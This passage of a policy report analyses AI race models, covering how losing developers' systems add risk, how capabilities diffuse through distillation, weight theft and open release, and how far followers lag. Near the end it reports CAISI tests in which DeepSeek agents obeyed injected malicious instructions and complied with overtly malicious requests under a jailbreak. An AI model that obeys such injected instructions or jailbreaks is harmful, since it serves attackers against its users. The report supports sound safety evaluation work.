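The weights γ and 1 − γ add up to one, so a second system adds no risk by itself. If both systems have a safety level of 0.9, the total risk is 10 percent for any value of γ, although two independent risks of 10 percent would combine to 19 percent.

The weights also affect incentives, because giving the loser's system more weight automatically gives the winner's system less. A state that expects to win therefore becomes less responsible for what its own system does. But if the follower's system is an additional danger, the leader's system remains just as dangerous, and the leader has as much reason as before to make it safe.

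The table applies all four rules to one race. Neither state knows its own capability or its rival's, enmity is 0.9, capabilities lie between 0 and 1.44, and the better performer always wins. The first two rows use the formula from Emery-Xu and colleagues. The other two use the same payoffs and change only the rule for combining the risks.

| How the risks combine | Risk if both keep a safety level of 0.80 | Safety level both choose | Risk after they choose |
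|---|---|---|---|
| Only the winner's system counts | 20% | 0.80 | 20% |
| Equal-weighted average | 20% | 0.44 | 56% |
| The less safe system decides | 20% | 0.88 at best | 12% at best |
| Independent chances | 36% | 0.88 | 23% |

When the two systems succeed or fail independently, a state gets nothing unless its own system works, whoever wins the race. It therefore has a reason to be careful even if it loses, and it chooses slightly more safety than it would if only the winner's system counted. The total risk still rises from 20 to 23 percent because both systems have to work instead of one.

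The loser's system adds much more risk when both states are already careless. If capabilities lie between 0 and 0.72, the states are likely to be close, and they choose a safety level of 0.40 when only the winner's system counts. When the loser's system counts too and the two systems' risks are independent, they choose 0.44, but the risk rises from 60 to 81 percent.

A loser's system can make a race more dangerous by weakening everyone's reasons to be careful, or by being one more system that might go wrong. The model from Emery-Xu and colleagues includes only the first effect, which depends on their averaging rule. Their conclusion that risk rises as the loser counts for more is probably right in many cases, but the size of the increase isn't a good guide to how much risk a second dangerous system would add.

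When the less safe system determines everyone's safety, the best outcome that can last is a safety level of 0.88. Any lower level can also last if both states choose it, because a state that is more careful than its rival gives up performance without making anyone safer.

### When states know their own capability

Suppose each state knows its own capability but not its rival's. When only the winner's system counts, more capable states choose more safety, because they can do so and still expect to win.

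When enmity is 1, capabilities range from 0 to 2, and the better performer always wins the race, each state sets its safety level at half its capability. The risk is 33 percent, as in the basic race. If the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's, each state sets its safety level at only a third of its capability, and the risk rises to 67 percent.

Half of that increase would occur even if nobody changed their behaviour. The loser is the less capable state and so has the lower safety level, which means that counting its system equally would by itself raise the risk from 33 to 50 percent. The weaker incentives account for the other 17 points.

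Emery-Xu and colleagues call the first half of the increase a selection effect, because the states that lose are the ones that cut the most corners. Fernández Domingos and Han's experimental game weakly supports the idea that trailing makes people careless.

They also describe a second kind of selection. When enmity is below 1, a state cares a little about what its own system will do if the state loses. A state with low capability will probably lose anyway, so it gives up little by being careful. The least careful states are then fairly capable ones, which are also more likely to win. This is hard to reconcile with the first kind of selection, which depends on the weak states being the careless ones.

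It is hard to tell from the paper how strong this second effect is. Its one specific example, in which every state with below-average capability takes full precautions, requires γ below 0.5, but the paper otherwise considers only values of 0.5 or higher.

### When both capabilities are public

When both states know both capabilities and the better performer always wins, no pair of safety levels is stable once the loser's safety counts, unless enmity is 1 or the lead is very large. So the opening example can't be reworked by changing γ alone.

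A laggard that is sure to lose would take every precaution, because it now cares about the safety of its own system and gains nothing by rushing. The leader could then take more precautions and still win. But that would give the laggard a chance to overtake by taking fewer precautions, so the leader would have to cut back again. In the basic race, the laggard could threaten to rush without giving up anything it valued, but now the threat requires it to accept more risk from its own system.

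Some luck in the race can solve this problem. With a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.9 and an m of 10, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.31 and the laggard 0.18 if only the winner's system counts, and the risk is 73 percent. If both systems count equally, they choose 0.22 and 0.02, and the risk is 88 percent. Averaging the original safety levels would have given a risk of 75 percent, so most of the rise comes from weaker incentives for safety.

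The leader also loses its advantage in this example. With equal weights, a state's precautions affect the risk equally whether it wins or loses, so the leader and the laggard face the same trade-off. The leader uses its whole lead of 0.2 for extra safety and wins only half the time.

Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate races with public capabilities because the equations have no simple solution. The risk rises steadily as γ falls from 1 to 0.5, with an enmity of 0.9, capabilities between 0 and 1.44, and an m of either 5 or 10. The same is true in their simulations of the other two information settings.

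Another set of simulations varies enmity, with capabilities between 0 and 0.72. More enmity raises the risk, especially when the race is highly decisive and the winner and loser count almost equally. In such races the risk can get close to its maximum while enmity is still low. Calming the rivalry between two states might then have to reduce enmity a great deal before the risk fell much.

### When the least restrained system decides

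*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a contest in which every player deploys. Each player decides how loosely to restrict its system, for example how much an AI may do on its own. A looser system is stronger and more dangerous. Beyond some threshold of looseness, the technology causes a catastrophe. Nobody knows the threshold, but it is the same for every player, so the risk depends only on the loosest system.

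If there is no catastrophe, the players compete with the systems they have. A player's chance of winning is its looseness raised to the power α (alpha), divided by the sum of the same quantity for all players. Alpha measures how strongly the contest favours the strongest system, much as m does in the other model. The same formula can represent each player's share of a market.

A catastrophe is worth −1 to every player, surviving without winning is worth 0, and winning is worth π (pi), the value of winning compared with the loss from a catastrophe. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, recalled that his first reaction to the idea that an atomic bomb might ignite the oceans was that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. Polborn takes this as a π of 0. Someone with a π of 1 would accept a coin toss between winning and a catastrophe.

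All players end up with equally loose restrictions. A player that is stricter than another can loosen its restrictions to the other's level without adding any risk, because the looser system already determines the danger, and doing so improves its chance of winning. So any player that values winning at all will match the loosest. The risk of catastrophe no longer affects its decision, much as it doesn't affect either player's decision in Tan's model of who deploys first.

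The player who most values winning, the one with the highest π, determines how lax everyone is about safety. A common level of laxity can last only if no player wants to exceed it, and this player is the most tempted to, so if they are content to stay, everyone else is too. A cautious majority therefore makes no difference in this model, because the cautious players copy the least cautious one and their systems become just as dangerous.

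The most eager player holds back because of the extra risk it would create. Polborn measures this risk with the survival elasticity, the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when restrictions become 1 percent looser. If loosening restrictions by 1 percent lowers the chance of survival from 60 to 58.8 percent, a fall of 2 percent, the elasticity is 2.

Suppose that N players are equally loose and the most eager one considers loosening by another 1 percent. Its chance of winning, if everyone survives, rises by α(N − 1)/N² percentage points, and each point is worth π to it. On the other side, its chance of survival falls by the elasticity. What it loses in a catastrophe is 1 plus the prize it could have expected, π/N. It has no reason to go further if

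α(N − 1)π / [N(N + π)] ≤ survival elasticity.

The left side measures the pressure to be reckless. With π = 0.5 and α = 2, it is 0.20 for two players, 0.19 for three and 0.15 for five.

Polborn's example assumes that the danger grows in proportion to looseness. The pressures above then give a 17 percent chance of catastrophe with two developers, 16 percent with three and 13 percent with five. These are the lowest risks that can last. A single developer would take no risk in this example, because it wins anyway.

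The players gain nothing from this risk. If two players are equally lax about safety, each has the same even chance of winning as if both were perfectly safe. When π is 0.5, the contest would be worth 0.25 to each player under perfect safety, but it is worth about 0.04 at a 17 percent risk.

The risk can be high even when the gain from winning is small. If that gain is only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, two players accept a 7 percent risk when α is 3 and a 42 percent risk when α is 30. If the strongest system is nearly certain to win, every player drops all restrictions.

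Polborn concentrates on the safest stable outcome, but total recklessness is always stable too, because a player who holds back alone loses strength without saving anyone. The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued that people facing this kind of problem will settle on the best outcome, and Polborn notes that they do if they move one after another and can see each other's choices. Developers who work in secret may not reach that outcome, so the percentages above are better read as minimums.

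The result that everyone is equally loose also assumes that loosening is free. If players have to spend money to make their systems more powerful and dangerous, those who value winning much less than the others may stop earlier. A follower with little to gain might then be safer than the leader.

### Whether more rivals make the race worse

Polborn finds that a race is most dangerous with two developers. Being slightly more reckless is less likely to put a developer ahead of four rivals than ahead of one, but a catastrophe is just as bad for that developer however many others it harms.

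This holds only when π is below 1. Polborn considers that a mild assumption, since almost anyone would refuse a coin toss between a prize and a catastrophe, but race models often assume the opposite. A state with an enmity of 0.9 gains 0.9 by winning instead of losing to a safe rival, and loses only another 0.1 if the rival's victory turns into a catastrophe. Its π is 0.9/0.1, or 9. A state's π is below 1 only if its enmity is below 0.5.

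With a π of 9 and an α of 2, the pressure is 0.82 for two players, 1.00 for three, 1.04 for four and 1.03 for five, so a race between four is the most dangerous. Which of these cases is more realistic depends on who is racing. Companies that mainly want profits may well have a π below 1, while hostile governments may have a π of 1 or more.

The assumption that every system has the same threshold matters even more, because it makes five equally loose systems in Polborn's model no more dangerous than one. If the systems instead failed independently and nobody changed their behaviour, two with a 17 percent risk each would have a total risk of 31 percent, and five with a 13 percent risk each would have 49 percent. Players would probably respond by being more careful, but it is far from clear that this would offset the whole increase in risk.

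*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* considers AI companies that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable, under two assumptions about danger. If the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of companies, each new company makes the others race harder, because each is responsible for a smaller share of the danger. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, companies may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases the paper calculates.

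The first assumption resembles the weighted average in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model and also produces weaker incentives. The second is closer to giving each system an independent chance of failure. So whether an extra developer makes the others more careless or just adds another system that could fail again depends on how the risks combine.

### A follower who chooses again after losing

The two main models differ in how they represent followers. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states differ in capability, and a laggard usually has to take fewer precautions to compete. In Polborn's model, no player starts ahead, and any player can make its system as strong as any other by loosening the restrictions. All players are therefore equally dangerous, so the model doesn't cover a follower who is a year behind.

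In both models, each player chooses its level of safety once, before anyone has won, and keeps it, so neither includes a follower who loses and then chooses again.

Stafford and colleagues come closer, because the two states in their model choose again in every period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful AI it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker one that it understands better. Knowledge grows by chance, so the state that is behind may catch up. Either state can cause a catastrophe.

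The laggard in this model is often cautious. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is far behind, it doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But if enmity is high and the laggard is close enough to have a real chance of winning, it gambles. In that case, the risk falls if the laggard catches up, because it no longer has to gamble to win.

The laggard also has reason to hold back when its own system could cause a catastrophe. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. When that chance is between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard can hold back, and the overall risk drops. Making the technology slightly safer can therefore raise the overall risk, because the laggard deploys again. The example covers only the least risky way the states might play, and it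 depends on several other assumed inputs.

However, the game in this model ends when one state wins, so the loser can no longer cause a catastrophe. This gives states an extra reason to deploy early. That reason would be much weaker if the loser could still deploy afterwards.

If the loser could reset its safety level after the race in the model from Emery-Xu and colleagues, it would take every precaution at any enmity below 1. Safety's only drawback in the model is a lower chance of winning, and the loser has already lost, so follower risk would disappear from the model.

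That is too optimistic, because safety also takes time and money, and a second system is worth more the sooner the follower has it. A model of the follower's choices needs to include a prize for coming second that shrinks with delay. It also needs to include what the first success has changed, such as any safety methods the follower can copy and defences the leader has built.

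## How capabilities reach followers and how long it takes

A developer that loses the race can add to the danger only once it has a comparable system. How soon that happens depends on diffusion, the spread of capabilities from the leader to others by any route. The faster capabilities spread, the less time the leader has to act.

A follower can work out the leader's methods for itself, learn them from papers and new employees, train on the leader's outputs, steal the leader's model, download a publicly released model, or wait until the same capability is cheap to build. Most followers do several of these at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

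### Independent rediscovery

When a leader achieves a capability, followers learn at least that it is possible. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners attempted more seriously once somebody had run it. Followers still need the chips, the data and researchers good enough to find a method.

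The best-known case is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024 and kept its training method secret. A little over four months later, on 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched several of its test scores. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ computing operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. The guess about o1 is very rough, but R1 probably took less computation to train.

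A strong rival may not even need to hear about a new capability, because it is already working on the same thing. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The model was so good at hacking that Anthropic offered it to only a few dozen organisations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI* cited a report that OpenAI was about six months from having anything comparable. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, sixteen days after the Mythos announcement. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published that July, counts both models among the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute has seen. The two may not have been equally capable, but GPT-5.5 came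 much sooner than the report suggested.

### Published research and staff moves

A follower can learn all or part of a method from a paper or a new employee. It still has to pay for the training run and for the experiments that show which ideas work on its own models.

Even a rough outline of a method can help followers a great deal. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was far ahead of its competitors when it appeared in late 2020. A small academic team knew roughly how it was built but not the details. Within seven months the team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much computing power to train as AlphaFold 2.

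Leading AI companies now publish much less than they used to. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They think that improvements in efficiency now spread mainly when employees change companies. Employees can also tell a new employer about failed experiments, which papers seldom report.

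However, staff move both to and from the leading companies. Researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, but the leaders can outbid almost anyone. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Leaders can also read whatever followers publish.

Epoch AI doubts that a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power could make up the difference by borrowing ideas. Even a follower that fully understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep working during those months. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now known as Z.ai) use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could copy what works.

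### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the same abilities. The follower gets examples of what the leader's model does, but not the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or the method used to train it. The follower needs access to the leader's model, a reasonably good model of its own, and the chips to train it.

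The fullest public account of distillation by competitors is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic says three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The companies mainly wanted Claude's skill at reasoning, programming and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

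Anthropic has an interest in this account, because it favours limits on chip exports to China and argues in the same post that distillation makes Chinese companies look more inventive than they are. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. But Just Security reported that OpenAI separately told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had evaded OpenAI's access restrictions to collect outputs.

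How much data 16 million exchanges contain depends on their length. If each ran to about 10,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one), as Epoch AI assumes, MiniMax collected more than 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to pass R1's abilities on to smaller models, so MiniMax had plenty. On the same assumption, DeepSeek collected about 1.5 billion tokens from Claude, which is enough to improve particular skills but probably not to account for a whole model's abilities.

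Distillation works less well for smaller models. On a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a follower match a leader's broad abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. The follower still needs to train its model by trial and error for it to reason well on unfamiliar tasks.

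A more recent accusation shows how hard it is to judge the effect of distillation from outside. In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which did about as well as the best American models on several tests. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training it on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 had been public for only about five weeks by then. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it could have used Fable 5's outputs only late in training, although it could have used outputs from older Claude models throughout.

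Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than at ordinary programming. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain this, since Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests and there would have been few such answers to copy. The results fit that explanation, but they would have been the same if the company had put little effort into hacking. If distillation is the reason, a leader can slow the spread of a dangerous ability by refusing to display it in public.

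### Stolen and leaked weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model without having to train it. Modern models are also small enough to move easily. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, that is 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive and takes about six hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

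A thief who steals a model's weights gets only that version, and its owner will soon have a better one. The thief needs many expensive chips to run the model at scale, and needs data, methods and skilled people, which the weights don't include, to build the next one. A state with its own AI industry may have all of these. A criminal group probably wouldn't, though it might not care about building the next model.

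The standard example of a leak is the release of the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. Meta offered it to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download. Hobbyists and academics improved on it so quickly that by 4 May a Google engineer had argued, in a memo that also leaked, that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or lasting advantage over competitors. Scott Logic's *The Rise of Open Weights* calls the memo highly prescient.

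The leak shows how fast people can build on weights once they have them, but LLaMA was well behind the best models of its day. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) gives its successor, Llama 2, a combined score of 39.9 on problems typical of the period, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The theft of a leader's best model would matter much more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' security as low, which suggests that a capable state could steal one. A state that had already done so would have good reason to keep it secret, so the lack of a known case isn't very reassuring.

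### Open release

A developer can also release an open-weight model, which means publishing the weights for anyone to download. People who download it legally get the same weights a thief would steal, along with instructions for using them. The developer can't undo the release, because it can't delete the copies people have saved.

The most relevant case so far is GLM-5.3, a 320-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It was strong enough at hacking that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with outside partners. The company then released them under a licence that lets anyone use and change them, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports.

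Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on 100 difficult tasks that required taking full control of a program by exploiting a flaw in it. In results that Willison (2026) quotes, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 percent of trials, Claude Mythos Preview in 6 percent, and earlier models, including GLM-5.2, in none. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 by 17 August, a little over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic had limited access to Mythos Preview so that defenders could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. This gave defenders those four months plus Z.ai's two weeks.

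Open releases also help other developers build their own models. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, aiproem relays an explanation from people in the field that DeepSeek publishes a strong general model and other Chinese companies catch up by adding their own later stages of training. This is second-hand, but it would explain how companies with modest budgets stay so close together.

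Someone who downloads a model mainly needs hardware to run it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that, on a widely used index of AI ability, the best model that runs on a single server scores ten points below the top model, and the best that runs on a single chip scores 23 points below. An earlier analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough to run on a home computer trailed the best models by a year or less.

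This route depends on somebody choosing to publish, and companies often change their minds. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but Meta later moved towards keeping its best models private. Baidu, by contrast, opened a model after DeepSeek's success with R1. Alibaba publishes most of its models but not its strongest ones. If the companies closest to the leader stopped publishing, open models would fall behind even if those companies' private models kept up.

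### Falling cost

Even a follower that copies nothing will eventually be able to afford what the leader has today. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues describe the process with a simple formula:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment)).

The function f_h converts dollars into computing operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function f_a converts operations into performance and improves as algorithms get better.

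These improvements have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year, which helps the leader as much as anyone. Followers therefore reach the leader's old level while the leader moves on to a new one.

According to figures cited by Pilz and colleagues, AI chips have doubled in computing power per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms have halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about 3.6 each year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would then reach the leader's present level in about 22 months. By that time the leader, with its budget unchanged, would have ten times its present effective computing power and would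 still be 22 months ahead. A follower with a twentieth of the leader's budget would need 28 months.

Tenfold gaps in computing power are realistic, since Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet measured lags are mostly two to ten months, far shorter than 22 months. Algorithms for language models may be improving faster than the older image-recognition figures suggest, but followers probably also gain a lot from copying.

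Leaders can widen the gap by spending more. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in computing power in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Leaders can also keep better algorithms to themselves or design their own chips. But the gap closes if performance reaches a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so no developer can be far ahead on that task.

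Whether a model is dangerous may depend more on its absolute level of skill than on how it compares with other models. If a model needs a certain level of skill to help somebody make a biological weapon, a follower's model becomes dangerous when it reaches that level, however far ahead the leader is by then. The leader's advantage is then useful only if better models can defend against worse ones. Pilz and colleagues think this may work for computer security but doubt it for biology.

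The cost of running a model is falling too. Mozilla finds that the price of the cheapest model of roughly GPT-4's quality fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or about threefold each year. That figure is based on list prices and doesn't measure how fast training is getting cheaper. Lower running costs matter most for followers who already have a model, since they can then use many more copies of it.

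### How far behind followers are

Most measurements of the delay compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model reached a given score to the day the weights of an open model that scored no higher became public. The scores come from an index that puts models of different ages on one scale.

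Epoch AI makes a similar comparison on its own index for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and averages the results. AISI compares models on hacking tasks. Mozilla fits a trend to data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a person. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) in five fields. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, combines 17 benchmarks, eight of which have at least some private questions.

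| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 64 days when the weights came out; 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, general ability | 175 days when the weights came out |
| Epoch AI | Best open model, general ability | 4 months on average; 6 under a stricter test |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
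| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

### Why the figures differ

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they are for different days. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model is released, then drops. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open model had come out in those 29 days. Raschka's figures are for release days, when the lag is lowest, while Epoch AI's daily average also includes the days between releases.

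The measured lag also depends on how catching up is defined. Test scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates its index many times with randomly resampled results. It generously counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of those recalculations. If the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rises from four months to six.

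The measured lag depends most on the choice of test. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, which CAISI chose before seeing any results, V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier. Across many models, the LessWrong analysis finds lags nearly twice as long on private tests as on public ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, and followers seem to do so more than leaders.

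Private tests can make the lag look longer than it is. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, which sometimes run them badly. This seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, especially since CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own cloud machines and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores as a check.

Kimi K3 shows that a model's position can vary widely by task. Before its release in July 2026, American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best American ones at building web pages. A week later, the British and American institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In 41 tasks based on real flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained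 the ability to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so in 20 tasks on average.

The gap between two models can vary even between two tests of hacking. According to Z.ai's figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent at finding flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8 percent. At turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent.

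AISI's range of four to seven months also reflects a difference between two kinds of test. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many more of them, although a real attack is more like the long simulation.

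Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month lag comes from a fitted trend in the length of task that models can complete. In the fit, that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open models. At the closed models' rate, a 4.4-month lag means that they can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months and then pull ahead, but none of the other evidence suggests that they will. The fit may rest on very few open models, since a reader of the LessWrong analysis could find no METR test of a Chinese model after November 2025.

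### What the measurements miss

All of these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. They don't measure how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, which a later calculation in this report needs. If Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump, followers could take longer to match it than they took to match earlier models. AISI warned in July 2026 that it couldn't tell from its results for older models whether this would happen. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test, published by late September, which suggests that the jump was within reach for at least one kind of hacking.

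Leaders also have models they haven't released. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and then took 218 days to release it. They suppose that Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released the related Fable 5 to the public. Adding 114 days to Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at release would raise it from 64 days to 178. This overestimates the lag, because the follower's model also existed before its release, but followers with fewer safety checks probably release their models sooner after training. The lead that includes unreleased models is the relevant one for a leader that intends to act on it.

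A high test score doesn't guarantee reliability in use. Cloutier and colleagues rate Kimi K3 above Fable 5 on their own combination of tests but still prefer Fable 5 for daily work. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

Unreliability matters more for some dangers than for others. A company can't sell an assistant that fails nine times in ten, but an attacker may need only one success. Attempts can also be cheap. AISI paid about $85 for a long run of the simulated attack with Claude Opus 4.5 and estimates the cost for DeepSeek V4 Pro at $1.19, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. Repeated attempts help the attacker only if the weaker model can succeed at all and the failures don't alert anyone.

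The runner-up may be another developer of closed models. On Epoch AI's index in May 2026, the best listed models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of each other, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. The best open model was nearly eight points below the top model. The open-closed lag is therefore a better guide to when a capability becomes available to almost anyone than to when a second developer has it. By the time the first open model reaches a given level, several companies may have had systems at that level for months.

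### Whether leads will grow

Estimates differ on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. By Epoch AI's measure, the average lag was three months between January 2023 and October 2025 and four months in early 2026. In the LessWrong analysis, the gap has been growing since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. AISI finds that the lag in hacking has shrunk, from between six and ten months for most of 2025 to between four and seven.

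Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open models take to match the first closed model of each new kind. Open models took 8.5 months for reasoning models and 4.8 months for agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer. The researchers see the time halving with each new kind. This trend is a weak basis for a forecast, because there have been only three kinds so far and there is some freedom in choosing which model counts as the first.

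Extrapolating such trends has already led to a wrong forecast. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* projected when open models would catch up, but on that date the best open model was 93 days behind by Raschka's count. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts, more cautiously, that open models won't keep up in every area.

The past may be a poor guide if AI starts doing much of the research. While only the leader has access to its best models, it can use them to build better ones. Epoch AI's April 2026 essay predicted that this would widen gaps between developers within a few years, but described the gains at the time as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing".

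Faster research can lengthen or shorten the lag, depending on whether followers speed up too. Suppose a follower is four months behind and the leader's pace doubles. If the follower's pace stays the same, after a year the lag is eight months and the difference in ability has grown from four to sixteen months of progress at the old pace. If the follower's pace also doubles, the lag falls to two months but the difference in ability stays the same. The lag can therefore shorten just because everyone is moving faster, even if followers aren't catching up in ability.

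Followers get some help from AI too, since they can use open models and buy access to most of the leaders' public ones. But they can't use the leader's unreleased models, and they have fewer chips for running copies of the models they can use.

The difference in chips could be decisive for Chinese developers. A developer with ten times a rival's computing power could run about ten times as many copies of the same AI researcher. That wouldn't produce ten times the progress, because some experiments have to wait for others, but the advantage would still be large. Epoch AI warns that the gap could widen in the near term, because American companies are building data centres with millions of chips each while limits on chip exports hold Chinese companies back.

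Chinese developers can partly make up for this by renting computing power through the cloud or smuggling chips. Kratsios alleges that Moonshot has used advanced Nvidia chips covered by American export controls. China may also catch up in making its own chips, although Epoch AI doesn't expect that to narrow the gap much in the next two or three years.

AI-assisted research will most likely widen the gap in ability between the leader and followers with far fewer chips, even if the lag in months changes little. The case for a growing lead over other large American companies is much weaker, because they have similar numbers of chips and strong unreleased models. Theft could cancel either lead. A thief with few chips would still run fewer copies of the model than the leader, but it might not need many to cause a catastrophe.

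## How dangerous followers' systems are, and whether they fail for the same reasons

Race models predict that developers who fall behind will take fewer precautions. If that is right, the systems that arrive second and third will be more dangerous than the first. Tests from 2025 and 2026 support part of the prediction. Chinese followers' models are easier to misuse than the leaders', but there is much less evidence that they are more likely to escape their makers' control.

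### Tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI, the American government's testing centre, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. In one test, an AI agent worked for a user while an attacker slipped it malicious instructions. DeepSeek's agents were 12 times more likely than the American ones to obey the attacker, according to GovConExec. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

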